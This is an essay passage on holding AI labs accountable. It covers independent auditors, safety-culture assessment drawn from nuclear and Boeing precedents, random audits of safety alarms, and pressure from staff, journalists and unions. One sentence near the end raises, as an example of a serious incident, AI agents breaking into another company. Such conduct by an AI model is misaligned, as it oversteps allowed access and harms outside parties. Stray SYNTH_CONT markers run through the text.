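Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether an AI system is safe, and there may be too few qualified AI evaluators to assign them at random. The Gujarat result is still a reason to have someone other than the labs choose and pay the auditors, which the embedded-evaluator pledges of 2026 don't do. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator with the power to punish, and without such a regulator an honest audit can only embarrass a company.

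### Can an auditor assess culture?

Nuclear regulators concluded that they had to try to change safety culture. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's managers had put production ahead of safety and missed years of warning signs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later added safety culture to its inspections, and it can expect a badly performing plant to commission an independent assessment of its culture.

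Boeing has had a similar examination, which Congress ordered after the 737 MAX crashes. The expert reviewers surveyed and interviewed employees and read company documents. In February 2024 they reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Outsiders can therefore learn things about a company's culture that they would not find in a published policy. It is less clear that the assessment changes anything. Weeks before the report appeared, and more than five years after the first crash, a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

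Surveys are also easy to influence once their results matter. Employees who believe in their company, or own a valuable stake in it, may give the answers that protect it. Companies such as Anthropic that recruit for belief in a mission will probably score well however they behave.

An auditor could avoid some of these problems by examining decisions instead of attitudes. She could choose twenty safety alarms at random from the past year and find out who received each one, how long they took to respond and whether any work stopped. She could do the same with employees' objections to launches, and check what happened to the people who raised them. Silbey's objection has less force against this method, because the method shows who has power as well as what people say they value. It would also show how often warnings override deadlines when no accident has yet made the news. Neither OpenAI's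 published reports nor its critics can settle that question.

### Pressure from staff and journalists

New laws and audit bodies take years to set up, and Wiblin argues that AI is moving too fast to wait for them. He argues that staff, investigative journalists and informed critics need to be able to hold a company to account immediately. He thinks these groups have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort, and he credits both the companies' fear of losing staff and the many people inside the companies who want to do the right thing.

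The evidence supports him in cases where the change was easy to make and the company could not comfortably defend its conduct in public. OpenAI changed its exit agreements within about a week of Vox's first report. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite its draft bill. Google stopped putting its lifetime ban on criticism into new contracts two weeks after the BBC wrote about it. Pressure achieved much less against Google's Pentagon contract, where a powerful customer was pushing for the opposite.

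DeepMind's union campaign aims to raise the cost of controversial projects until "they are not worth it", Fortune reported. A strike by researchers whom Google can't easily replace would do this far more directly than a petition. But a union represents what its members want, which may not be what is safe. DeepMind's staff organised mainly over military work, and employees who hold shares might oppose a pause that lowered the shares' value.

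Journalists and campaigners depend on leaks, which labs punish and which sometimes expose real secrets. They also do best with scandals that are easy to explain, such as a gagging clause. A slow decline in how carefully engineers read their monitoring logs is harder to turn into a story until there has been a serious incident, such as agents breaking into another company.

Employees may also lose some of their influence, as the title of Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* suggests. The piece calls them a rare bulwark against authoritarian pressure on the industry. But the labs are trying to automate their own research, and a company that needs fewer researchers has less to fear when they threaten to leave. Staff who want a right to refuse work, or a protected way to contact an outside auditor, are more likely to win it now than after that automation succeeds.
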